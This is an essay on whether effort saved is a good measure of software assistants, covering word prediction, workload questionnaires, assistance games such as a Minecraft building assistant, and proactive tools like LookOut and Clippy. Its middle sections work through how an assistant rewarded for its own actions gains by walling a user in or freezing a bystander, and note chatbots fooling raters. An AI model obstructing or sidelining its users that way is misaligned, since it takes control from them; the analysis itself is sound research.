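# Is saving the user effort the right measure of a good assistant?

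## What effort-saving measures count and what they assume

A software assistant helps a person with a task, either by making the person's own steps easier or by carrying out some of them itself. Examples range from the word suggestions above a phone keyboard to a chatbot that drafts a report from a short request. People who build and study assistants often judge them by how much work they spare the user, which is natural because sparing people work is much of what assistants are for. But an assistant can also lower the user's workload by doing work or making choices that the user wanted, or needed, to keep. A measure that rewards both kinds of saving equally may mislead the people who rely on it, and an assistant trained to score well on it may learn the wrong habits.

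User effort is the actions, time and attention a task takes, or the strain felt by the person doing it. An effort-saving measure is a score that rises as the user's effort falls compared with working alone. People working "alone" usually still have some tool, often an older one such as a keyboard that already suggests words. Attention is hard to record directly, so studies mostly count actions, time the task, or ask people how strained they felt.

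### Actions, time and strain

The best-known count of actions comes from research on augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), the devices and methods that people use when they cannot rely on speech. Many AAC users type what they want to say, slowly, and the device tries to guess the next word. Researchers score the guessing by keystroke savings:

$$\text{keystroke savings} = 1 - \frac{\text{keystrokes with help}}{\text{keystrokes without help}}$$

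A message that takes 50 key presses letter by letter and 20 with prediction scores 0.6, or 60%.

Researchers usually calculate keystroke savings by simulating a "perfect" user who never mistypes and picks the right word as soon as it appears, as Trnka and McCoy (2008) explain in *Evaluating Word Prediction*. The simulated user enters an existing text, which stands in for whatever a real user wants to write. Small decisions about what counts as a keystroke also change the score. Trnka and McCoy counted a capital letter as one press, left out most punctuation because AAC users tend to skip it, and included the key that makes the device speak, which lowered savings by up to 1%.

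They also calculated how high the score could go. On a collection of transcribed conversations, their system saved 58.7% of keystrokes with five suggestions on screen, while perfect prediction of every word would have saved 78.4%. The remaining 21.6% are the key presses needed to confirm each word. They noted that a score of 100% was impossible because the system would have to predict the whole text without a single key press. The 78.4% limit assumes that the user chooses word by word. A chatbot that writes a page from a one-line request gets much closer to 100%, partly because the person has chosen much less of the text.

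The same ratio works for any task that divides into steps. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, scored assistants by 1 − U/N, where N is the number of actions the user would need without the assistant and U is the number they took with it. In one of their games, a person moved through a grid of rooms to fetch an object while the assistant tried to open the right doors ahead of time. The better version of the assistant cut 750 user actions to 339, an average saving of 55%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%. In another game, twelve computer science students cooked dishes from recipes, and the assistant cut 3,188 actions to 1,175. The researchers used their own judgment to add a rule that the ratio does not require. They did not let the cooking assistant pour ingredients into the bowl, because pouring is irreversible.

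An assistant can also be designed to minimize the number of actions the user takes. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, describe a program that helps a person steer a cursor to a spot on the screen. The designer wants the user to make as few movements as possible, so the program receives a reward of −1 for every round of the interaction. The best policy is therefore the one that ends the task soonest.

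Time saved is calculated in the same way as keystroke savings, with minutes in place of key presses. In *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication*, Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2023) tested a system in which the user types little more than the first letter of each word and a language model offers whole phrases to choose from. One participant, a man left paralysed and unable to speak by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), types by looking at letters on a screen. When entering scripted dialogue, he went from 4.05 words per minute on his usual gaze keyboard to 6.54. That is 61% faster but a time saving of 38%, since a ten-word sentence drops from about 148 seconds to 92. Each key press took him between three and a half and five seconds, so avoiding one saved him a lot of time, whereas people typing by hand with a similar version saved keystrokes without getting faster overall.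 Measuring time captures the reading and waiting that a keystroke count misses, but it still treats time spent on drudgery the same as time spent making up one's mind.

The standard instrument for measuring felt strain is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, originally for aviation. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) describes workload as the burden that getting the job done places on the human operator. The HRI Scale Database's entry, *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), groups the questionnaire's six scales into demands on the person (mental, physical and temporal) and the person's interaction with the task (effort, frustration and performance). The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high rating is bad on every scale.

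Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, set out the full scoring procedure. The participant sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the participant picks a scale becomes its weight, *w*, between 0 and 5. The participant also rates the task from 0 to 100 on each scale, which gives *r*, and the index is the weighted average:

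$$\text{TLX} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

Suppose a person rates a task 80 for mental demand, 70 for effort, 60 for temporal demand, 40 for frustration, 30 for performance and 10 for physical demand. If the respective weights are 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 and 0, the index is 64. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which gives 48 here. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions, with mixed results on which was more sensitive. Either version can measure effort saved if the same task is scored with and without the assistant.

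Different forms of effort often rise and fall together. *Enhancing Hybrid Eye Typing Interfaces with Word and Letter Prediction* (2023) reports that an eye-typing interface with both word and letter prediction saved around 40% of keystrokes and had the lowest average rating on all six scales of the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. But Hart points out that watching a display for rare events can produce a very high workload through boredom, even though it requires almost no action. An assistant that leaves its user only to supervise might therefore do very well on a count of actions and badly on the questionnaire.

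### Why people use them

One reason to use effort measures is that they are easy to collect. Simulating a typist requires no paid participants, and any computer can log clicks. NASA's workload questionnaire is also quick. Among the 20 people who completed Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's small study, the median time was 81 seconds for the version without weights and 156 seconds for the full one. NASA lets anyone use or translate the questionnaire without permission. Researchers can also use effort scores to compare systems that have little else in common, at least if they agree on the baseline and on what counts as an action. Hart's survey covered 550 studies, from cockpits and power plants to cars and mobile phones.

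The better reason to measure saved effort is that people want to be spared chores, and for some the need is pressing. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) report in *It's Complicated* that speech runs at over 150 words per minute, while text-based augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) can be as slow as two. Some users press a switch several times to select a single letter, and tire or strain their eyes doing it, so counting switch presses measures something that matters to them. Frisch and colleagues recommend both that count and the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, but they warn against choosing measures because they are technically convenient. They want evaluations to start from what AAC users consider important, which includes speed but also control over what they say and how they come across.

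### Two assistants with the same score

Suppose a librarian has to write a report on whether the library should open on Sundays, and writing it alone would take 100 actions. Two assistants each reduce that to 40. The first fills in the predictable parts, such as the attendance tables and the description of current hours, and leaves the librarian two consequential choices, meaning decisions that change the result in a way the user cares about. The librarian has to choose which year to compare attendance with and whether to recommend Sunday opening. The second assistant makes both choices itself and leaves the librarian 40 actions of formatting and small corrections. The measure gives each assistant a score of 1 − 40/100, or 60%.

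Perhaps the librarian reads the finished draft, agrees with both choices and loses nothing. But the score would also be 60% if the librarian never noticed that the comparison year was a choice.

Changing the unit of effort probably makes matters worse. Deciding what to recommend takes longer than fixing a heading, so measuring time would tend to favour the assistant that decides by itself. The mental demand scale of the NASA-TLX would tend to favour it too, and none of the six NASA-TLX scales covers who made the decisions. Gori and colleagues' delegation fraction, the share of the steps open to both parties that the assistant performs, does not distinguish between the assistants either. If each assistant simply carried out the 60 missing steps, the fraction is 60% for both, because the recommendation counts the same as a table cell.

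### Four assumptions

The 60% is a correct count of saved actions in both cases. It also measures benefit if the user's goal is fixed and known, receiving help is no burden, the user's later ability does not matter, and the user does not care who acts.

Fern and colleagues built a version of the first assumption into their model. The user picks a goal from a finite list at the start of an episode and keeps it throughout. The assistant cannot see the goal but can infer it from what the user does, and the researchers proved that not knowing the goal at the start does little harm. In the simpler form of their model, the assistant offers the step that suits the largest share of the goals still possible. Each time the user rejects an offer, the total probability of the remaining goals falls by at least half, so with eight equally likely goals the user will reject at most three offers. The proof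 assumes that the goal does not change. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, describe a case where it does. A new parent asks for financial advice, then talks to colleagues and realises that the risk tolerance they first stated was wrong. An assistant that had already finished the plan would have saved the parent a lot of effort on something they no longer wanted. Similarly, the librarian may have no settled view about Sunday opening before looking at the figures.

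The proof also depends on the simpler model's assumption that an unhelpful action never leaves the user worse off than having no assistant. In the grid game, opening the wrong door does not hinder the user, so the assistant never has a reason to do nothing. On a real screen, however, offers of help take some attention even when the user ignores them. *Clinical Text Prediction with Numerically Grounded Conditional Language Models* (2016) made an early attempt to account for this. It pairs keystroke savings with a count of "unnecessary distractions", the suggested characters that a user has to scan but does not accept before finishing a word.

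Effort-saving measures stop counting when the task ends, so they leave out what the user is able to do later. Shen and colleagues describe a student who gets step-by-step answers from a chatbot, finishes the homework efficiently and does poorly on the next test. If tutors were judged by the number of actions they saved on the homework, the best one would hand over the completed exercise.

Fern and colleagues conclude from their model that it makes sense for an assistant "to try to completely replace the human" if it can do everything the user can without comparable effort. They add that people do not expect this of a secretary. The conclusion is reasonable where the user wants only the outcome. A designer who knew that a user wanted to make certain decisions in person could write that into the reward, but a count of actions leaves that preference out. Some players of the door game kept to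 their own fixed route whichever doors the assistant opened, and players told the researchers afterwards that they liked being able to take a less efficient path.

Plenty of chores, such as finding a folder, meet all four assumptions or come close enough. Fern and colleagues replayed 810 recorded requests to open or save a file, and their assistant cut the average from 2.6 clicks with the Windows default to 1.23. The person knows which file they want, a wrong suggestion wastes only a glance, few people hope to get better at browsing directories, and hardly anyone minds who opens the folder. Copying an address into a form and converting a table from one format to another are similar. But the same task often involves both chores and choices. Nearly every key press is a chore for the man who types with his eyes, for example, but what he says is still his choice.

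## How an assistant trained to share a goal can help or take over

Developers can use a measure of help to train an assistant as well as to grade one. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. If the reward were just the number of actions the user avoids, the program would learn to leave the user as little to do as possible. Assistance games set the reward more carefully. They are models in which a person and an assistant share one goal that only the person knows at first, and both score when either makes progress towards it.

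Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model was an early assistance game. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a much larger one to train an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. They present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to produce answers that people rate highly. A chatbot can sometimes earn those ratings by fooling people. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal, so an assistant gains nothing by making unhelpful work look good.

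### Two players, one reward

The game begins in a randomly chosen state, *s*, which describes the current situation, such as where the blocks are. The reward parameters, θ, are also chosen at random and encode the goal. For a programming task, θ might be a set of tests that the program should pass. Only the human can see θ. At each step *t*, the human takes an action, *a*ᴴ, and the assistant takes an action, *a*ᴿ (R for robot). Both receive the same reward, and the state changes. The assistant chooses its actions based on everything that has happened so far, because the human's past actions are its main evidence about the goal.

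Training aims for the pair's joint expected return:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\right]$$

Here *R*₁ is the reward both players receive in the first step, *R*₂ the reward in the second, and so on up to the last step, *T*. Each reward depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The 𝔼 averages over possible goals, starting states and chance events. The discount, γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 in the first step, 0.9 in the second and 0.81 in the third. In practice, researchers fix a model of how the human behaves and search for the assistant that earns the highest joint return when paired with that model.

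The formula leaves open what the reward contains. Fern and colleagues' door game gave a penalty of 1 for each door the user opened and none for doors the assistant opened, so the only aim was to spare the user effort. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply assistance games to assistants built on language models. Their reward is the value of reaching the goal minus the burdens on the user, such as reading questions, writing answers or receiving the wrong help. They assume that the user delegates all actions outside the conversation to the assistant, so the division of that work is fixed in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues' reward depends only on progress towards the goal, not on effort.

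### Building a house from a hidden blueprint

In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of Minecraft, a game about building things out of cubes, a human and an assistant share an 11 by 10 by 10 grid where they can move around, place blocks and break them. Only the human can see the goal house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

The reward uses the edit distance, *d*, which is the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current structure into the goal. If *s*′ is the state after both players have acted, the reward is:

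$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta)$$

The paper's printed formula reverses the two terms, which would reward mistakes, but the text beside it gives +1 for a correct action and −1 for an incorrect one. If the house is 40 actions from completion and each player places a correct block, the distance drops to 38 and both receive 2, regardless of who placed which block. Without a discount, the rewards would add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, however long the building took. The discount, 0.95 in training, adds a reason to finish sooner.

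A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this game. Early in training, the assistant could not predict what the house should look like, so most of its blocks were wrong. Its reward also depended on the human's moves, which obscured the effect of its own. The clearest pattern in the rewards was that touching blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

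AssistanceZero, the researchers' own algorithm, separates estimating the goal from deciding how to act. A neural network uses the history of the game to estimate the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house. It also predicts what the human will do next. The program then plans by simulating sequences of moves. It picks a move for the assistant, draws a likely reply from its predictions about the human, estimates the reward by averaging over possible goals, and repeats. In the game, it tends to make the moves that do well in many simulated sequences. AlphaZero, which mastered chess and go, plans similarly, but it is always given the rules for winning.

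The averaging makes the assistant hold back when it is unsure. If it thinks a position should hold stone with probability *p*, the expected immediate reward for placing stone there is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. At 70% that is 0.4, so the block is worth placing. At 25% it is −0.5, so the assistant does better to wait or work elsewhere. It could dig out a foundation, for instance, which takes much less knowledge of the house than decorating it.

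The assistant also needs a simulated human to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues made one by recording five people over 18 building sessions, training a program to imitate them, and adding some planning so that it would build at a realistic speed. After ten minutes alone, it had finished 75% of a house on average, compared with 80% for real people. Simulated humans that only maximized reward had finished 99% or more by then, and the assistants that practised with them were the worst.

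On houses that the assistant had not seen in training, the simulated human took 245 actions when working alone and completed 90.0% of the house. With the assistant, the human took 179 actions, 27% fewer, and the pair completed 92.6%. The assistant built 26% of the house, close to the share of actions saved. The rise in completion is within the margins of error, so the safest conclusion is that the human saved actions without the pair completing less of the house. Only placing and breaking blocks counted as actions, so these totals leave out walking around and watching what the assistant was doing.

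Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with two assistants trained by imitation. One predicted the human's next action and took it when confident, much as autocomplete does. The other also learned to copy an experienced player who had helped in half of the recorded sessions. They built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house and saved the simulated human about five actions.

### The study with real people

Sixteen people then tried the assistant. Each built one house five times, the first time for practice. They did one of the other four builds alone, one with the AssistanceZero assistant, one with the assistant that copied an experienced player, and one with a human expert. The order varied from person to person because people get faster at building a house they have built before. Participants saw the goal as a transparent blueprint over the game. None of the helpers could see the blueprint, and the researchers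 did not tell participants which helper they had.

Participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Because there were so few participants, each average is uncertain by 0.3 to 0.5 points. A rating of 3.1 is about the middle of the scale, so the assistant was moderately helpful but well short of the human expert. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone.

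Participants particularly liked how the assistant responded to corrections. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, the assistant builds the walls one block too high, the user breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps remove the rest. The user decides how high the walls should be with a single action, and the assistant does much of the tedious work that follows, so the user takes fewer actions while staying in charge.

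### When only the assistant's own blocks count

Before they had AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to rescue the standard algorithm by changing its reward. They paid the assistant only for its own correct blocks and ignored the human's, which removed much of the noise. The best assistant they trained this way, with an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block, built 7.2% of the house. It reduced the simulated human's actions from 200 to 191. (These numbers come from an earlier simulated human, which built more slowly.)

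They also warned that this reward could be dangerous. The assistant might learn to "prevent the human from taking actions so that it can take them instead", because it can no longer earn a point for a block once the human has placed it.

A small example shows how strong that incentive can be. Suppose ten blocks are left, both players know where they go, each player can place one block per step, and the discount is 0.9. If they share the work, they finish in five steps and earn 2 points per step:

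$$2(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^4) = 8.19$$

The assistant's own part is half of that, 4.10. If the assistant instead stops the human from building, perhaps by walling them in, it places all ten blocks itself and earns 1 point per step for ten steps:

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^9 = 6.51$$

| | Steps | User's actions | Joint return | Assistant's own part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User works alone | 10 | 10 | 6.51 | 0 |
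| Both build | 5 | 5 | 8.19 | 4.10 |
| Assistant blocks the user | 10 | 0 | 6.51 | 6.51 |

An assistant rewarded for its own blocks scores 6.51 by blocking the user and 4.10 by sharing. Blocking also saves the user more actions, all ten compared with five for sharing. But the joint return is higher for sharing, and is no higher for blocking than for having no assistant.

The example assumes that blocking is instant. If the assistant has to spend some steps on it while the user carries on building, the assistant's own return drops to 5.51 after one step, 4.61 after two and 3.80 after three, so blocking would still be worthwhile if it took one or two steps, but not three. Another problem with the own-action reward is that the assistant benefits from the user's mistakes, because it can get a point by removing a block the user placed wrongly. Under the joint reward, the mistake and its removal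 cancel out, apart from the time they waste.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not report that any of their assistants obstructed the human. Those trained on the own-action reward were mostly too poor at guessing the intended house to gain much from building it alone. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a similar case in simulation, where an assistant repeatedly froze a bystander who tried to move while the user was nearby. The assistant stopped a bystander rather than the user, but its goal did not include the bystander's success, just as the own-action reward does not count the user's blocks.

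The joint return protects the user in the ten-block example only because the work goes faster with two working than one. With no discount, both plans earn 10 and the assistant has no reason to prefer either. A much more capable assistant would also have little reason to let the user take part. If it could place nine blocks per step, finishing with the user's help would earn 10 and finishing alone would earn 9.9.

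The preference for sharing can even reverse if the shared reward includes a penalty for the user's effort, as Fern and colleagues' does. If each user action loses *c* points, sharing earns 8.19 − 4.10*c*, while blocking still earns 6.51 because the user does nothing. Once *c* is above about 0.41, blocking gives the higher joint return too. A designer who sets the penalty for each action at half the value of a block would thus have built an assistant that shuts the user out, even though the two officially share a goal.

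Some measures of time would reveal the problem. *MindZero* (2026) scores a block-building helper by speedup, meaning how much sooner the human's task is finished. In the example, sharing doubles the speed and blocking leaves it unchanged. Counting only the minutes the user spends working would not reveal the problem, because a user who is walled in does no work.

### When the assistant is wrong about the goal

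An assistant can also take over by mistake, while trying to do what the user wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a case with the same scoring of +1 for a correct block and −1 for a wrong one. One block already stands on top of another, and the human and then a robot each add one more to complete the shape. The human wants both new blocks at the side, but the robot considers one other shape possible, with one new block at the side and one on top.

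Suppose the robot starts out giving the human's real goal a probability of 20%. The human puts a block at the side. For someone with that goal, this was the only sensible move. For someone who wanted the other shape it was one of two equally good moves, so a robot that expects people to act as if they were building alone gives it a probability of one half. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the real goal is now:

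$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The robot still thinks the other shape is more likely, and puts its block on top. If the human puts the first block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which produces the same wrong shape. The human has no move that prevents this if the robot's initial probability for the real goal is below one third. The pair earn 0 instead of 2, so the robot loses as much as the human does.

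Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that assumes people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape would do better to place the first block on top, because the robot would then know where to put its own. So when a person places a block at the side, the robot can take this as a sign that they want both blocks there. The researchers prove that in games like this one, the robot then gets the shape right whatever it believed at first. The proof relies on people choosing their moves almost perfectly and losing nothing by signalling their goal. Real users will often choose less well than that, though the researchers argue that such a robot would at least be more responsive to what people do.

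The Minecraft participants could fix a mistake more simply, by breaking the wrong block and carrying on. But as *MindZero* describes the problem, a helper that commits too early to a guess about the user's goal may do a lot of work towards the wrong one, and a helper that waits too long has little left to help with. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids guessing by training the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, or influence over what happens next.

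### Why counting actions makes sense for a blueprint

Counting the user's actions is a reasonable way to measure help in Laidlaw and colleagues' task. Participants copy a house from a fixed blueprint, so each correct block the assistant places is one they would otherwise have had to put in the same spot, and the finished house is the same whoever builds it. Of the four assumptions behind effort-saving measures, this task most clearly meets the assumption that the goal is fixed.

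The researchers also report how much of the house gets built, because a user can take fewer actions without having been helped. With one of the failed PPO assistants, the simulated human took 194 actions instead of 200, but the pair completed only 68.2% of the house, compared with 70.8% for the simulated human alone. The assistant's own contribution was slightly negative because its mistakes outnumbered the correct blocks it placed.

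However, measuring completion would not reveal that an assistant had shut the user out. In the ten-block example, blocking produces a finished house with no user actions and a 100% share for the assistant, so it would match or beat sharing on all three scores that Laidlaw and colleagues report. For someone who only wants the blueprint copied, the harm is a longer wait, but blocking would be worse for most people who play Minecraft. In *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?*, Szlam, Gray and colleagues (2019) describe building as something players do for fun. They imagine a player who asks for a tower and then, while the assistant is building it, decides that every other block should be red.

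Changes of mind like that are also hard to fit into the theory. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient methods for a human and an assistant to provably learn to work together over many rounds. Over time, these methods earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, and the researchers prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The human's goal can differ from round to round, but all the goals must be fixed before the first round. If goals can depend on what happened in earlier rounds, they show fundamental limits on what can be learned. People who work out what they want by looking at what the assistant has made are closer to this harder case.

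Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in the same way. They suggest collecting written task descriptions, having one language model play the user, and having another judge at the end of the conversation whether the task is complete. The description would replace the blueprint. That seems workable for a program that has to pass a set of tests. It is less suitable for the librarian who is undecided about Sunday opening, because a description that already contained the recommendation would leave out the decision the librarian needs to make.

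The Minecraft houses come from an earlier project that asked people to build any house they liked, so the original builders faced decisions of this kind. The height of the walls, for example, was a consequential choice for them. The sixteen participants saw the blueprints after someone else had already made that choice.

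## When software should act without being asked

The Minecraft assistant started building unprompted, and when it placed a wrong block, the player could break it with one action. An unrequested action in everyday software often takes more effort to deal with. The user has to notice it, work out what changed, perhaps undo it, and then find their place again. Designers of proactive assistants, which offer help or act without being asked, therefore need a rule for when to step in. Counting the clicks saved is a poor rule because it leaves out the attention an offer takes, which is harder to measure.

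### Direct manipulation and software agents

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents both sides of a debate that two computer scientists held at two conferences in 1997 about how much initiative software should take. Ben Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his name for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the result within about a tenth of a second and can easily reverse it. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders with unexpected lines of dots. Clicking on the dots revealed groups the police had brought in on the same day in drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns a person can spot at a glance. He also argued that people can take responsibility for their decisions when they feel in control of their software and can predict what it will do.

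Pattie Maes defended software agents, programs that learn a person's interests and act on their behalf. She argued that people had more and more to keep track of on their computers and would have to delegate some of it, as they already do with human assistants. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could tell it to ask for $12, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months, and the agent then haggled for them. Maes added that people don't want to do some jobs themselves, however good the interface is. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want someone else to do it.

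Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, that users must be able to bypass them, and that she had chosen problems where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting a web page. Shneiderman accepted automation that works out of sight, like the controls that adjust a car engine when the driver presses the pedal, provided that people can still predict what the machine will do. Maes had also suggested that his autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Shneiderman found that almost all the pictures someone had taken with it during the debate were blurred, because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers.

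Neither of them offered a way for a program to work out whether a particular moment was a good one to step in.

### Waiting, asking or acting

In the 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research lists 12 principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the user or the software may start the next step. He illustrates them with LookOut, a program that read a person's email and offered to schedule meetings.

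When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to make an appointment or look at their calendar. The program had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It then had three options:

- It could wait, and do nothing unless the user clicked its icon.
- It could ask whether the user wanted an appointment.
- It could act, by opening the calendar and filling in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

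Without LookOut, the user had to open the calendar, find the day, and type in the time and subject.

The choice depends on utilities, which are scores from 0 to 1 for how good each outcome is for the user. Leaving the option of asking aside for now, there are four outcomes, because the program either acts or does not, and the user either wants the help or does not. If *p* is the probability that the user wants it, the expected utility of each option is:

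$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

$$EU(\text{not act}) = p\,u(\text{not act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{not act, unwanted})$$

Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user wants help, which is u(act, wanted) − u(not act, wanted). Let *C* be the cost of acting when the user does not, which is u(not act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Acting is better when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. The two options are equally good at the threshold probability:

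$$p^* = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

Suppose a designer sets the four utilities by thinking only about clicks. A wanted appointment scores 1 if the program creates it and 0.4 if the user has to make it by hand. If the user doesn't want an appointment, doing nothing also scores 1. Opening the calendar anyway scores 0.6, because the user can close it with a click or two. But the user may have been halfway through a difficult message and now has to start it again. A designer who counted that disruption might lower the score to 0.1.

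| | Clicks only | Disruption counted |
|---|---|---|
| u(act, wanted) | 1 | 1 |
| u(not act, wanted) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| u(not act, unwanted) | 1 | 1 |
| u(act, unwanted) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Benefit, *B* | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cost, *C* | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Threshold probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The difference matters for every message with a probability between 40% and 60%. At 50%, the click-based scores give acting an expected utility of 0.8 and not acting 0.7, so the program opens the calendar. Counting disruption lowers the utility of acting to 0.55, so the user would be better off if the program did nothing. Leaving out part of the harm of unwanted help always lowers the threshold for acting, so software built on click counts will act too often.

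Even wanted help can come at a bad moment. If the interruption lowers u(act, wanted) from 1 to 0.8, the threshold rises further, to 0.69. Horvitz points out that the situation can also lower the threshold. Someone in a hurry loses more by having to make the appointment by hand, and if the value of that outcome falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.5. A bigger screen can also lower it, because an unwanted window is less likely to cover what the user is reading.

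Asking creates two thresholds, one between waiting and asking and another between asking and acting. Suppose a quick question scores 0.8 whether or not the user wants the appointment. If the scores count disruption, LookOut should wait when the chance that the user wants the appointment is below 33%, ask between 33% and 78%, and act above that. With the click-based scores, it would switch from asking to acting at 50%. But questions also interrupt people. If a question scored only 0.65, asking would be best only between 58% and 61%, so a designer needs to know how much a question disrupts the user.

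LookOut also timed its offers to suit the user. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before turning to the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a limit, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. Users could change the utilities or set the two thresholds themselves. The paper describes a design but does not measure whether people got more done with LookOut than without it.

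One weakness is that the probability refers to whether the user has something to schedule, not whether they want the software to do it. LookOut kept learning by checking whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, but a person who likes to arrange their own week would produce the same evidence as one who would happily hand the job over. The utilities have to account for that difference, and a designer who sets them by counting clicks will give both people the same utilities.

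### Making wrong guesses cheap

Several of Horvitz's principles reduce the harm when the program guesses wrong. Users should be able to start or stop the help easily, and an offer should go away by itself if they ignore it. When LookOut asked its question aloud, the user could say "not now" or "go away", or just close the message. If the user didn't reply, the program waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want the help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

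Making offers easy to dismiss raises u(act, unwanted). If the score rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the program can reasonably offer help more often. Easy dismissal cannot bring the score back to 1, because the user has already looked at the offer before dismissing it.

Another principle is that a program should handle uncertainty by "doing less" but getting it right. If LookOut could not find a definite date in a message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month and left the user to choose.

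Suppose there is a 60% chance that a message refers to Thursday. Filling in Thursday saves the user four actions if that is the correct day, but adds five if it isn't, because the user has to notice the mistake, delete the appointment and find the correct day. The average saving is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5, or 0.4 actions. Showing the whole week saves two actions whichever day is correct, so filling in the day is better only when the chance that it is correct is above 78%.

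In this example, counting actions is enough to favour doing less, as long as the count includes any actions needed to repair mistakes. Doing less also lets the user see the rest of the week before choosing a day, which the count would not include. An assistant helping the librarian write about Sunday opening could likewise prepare attendance tables for two possible comparison years and let the librarian choose between them.

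### The Office Assistant

The best-known example of unwanted help is Microsoft's Office Assistant, an animated character that appeared in Office 97. It was a paperclip unless the user picked another character, and it soon became known as Clippy. It grew out of a research project with a much more cautious design. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), first presented in 1998, describes both the research and what Microsoft left out of the product.

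The researchers first tested how well human experts could do the job. They gave people tasks in Excel and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and sometimes offer advice. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who could see the person's screen but did not know what the tasks were. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure.

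Bad advice wasted people's time. They read it carefully even though they knew the system was experimental, and many began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and gave more advice along the same lines, which led people further from their task. With practice, the experts offered advice less often, broke it into small steps and began it with a condition, such as "if you are trying to do x". Judging an assistant by how often people take up its suggestions can therefore be misleading, because these users took up bad suggestions too.

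The Lumière prototype for Excel watched for signs of trouble, such as searching through several menus, undoing a recent step or suddenly pausing. It used these signs to estimate what the user needed and how likely they were to welcome help at that moment. If that likelihood passed a threshold the user had set, a small window appeared with suggestions. In one example, the window appeared after someone had searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and stopped.

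Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* describes how the researchers tried to keep these windows from getting in the way. Each had a "volume control", a slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more" that changed the threshold. The window did not take over the keyboard, so the user could keep typing into the spreadsheet. If the user ignored the window, it displayed an apology and closed.

The Office Assistant used Lumière's methods to interpret requests for help but not to decide when to interrupt. As Horvitz and colleagues explain, it kept no lasting record of the user's skills, considered only the most recent actions, and did not weigh the likely value of stepping in. The Office team instead wrote fairly simple rules for when the Assistant should offer a tip. Horvitz recalls that the researchers worried when they heard of this plan because they expected the tips to distract people.

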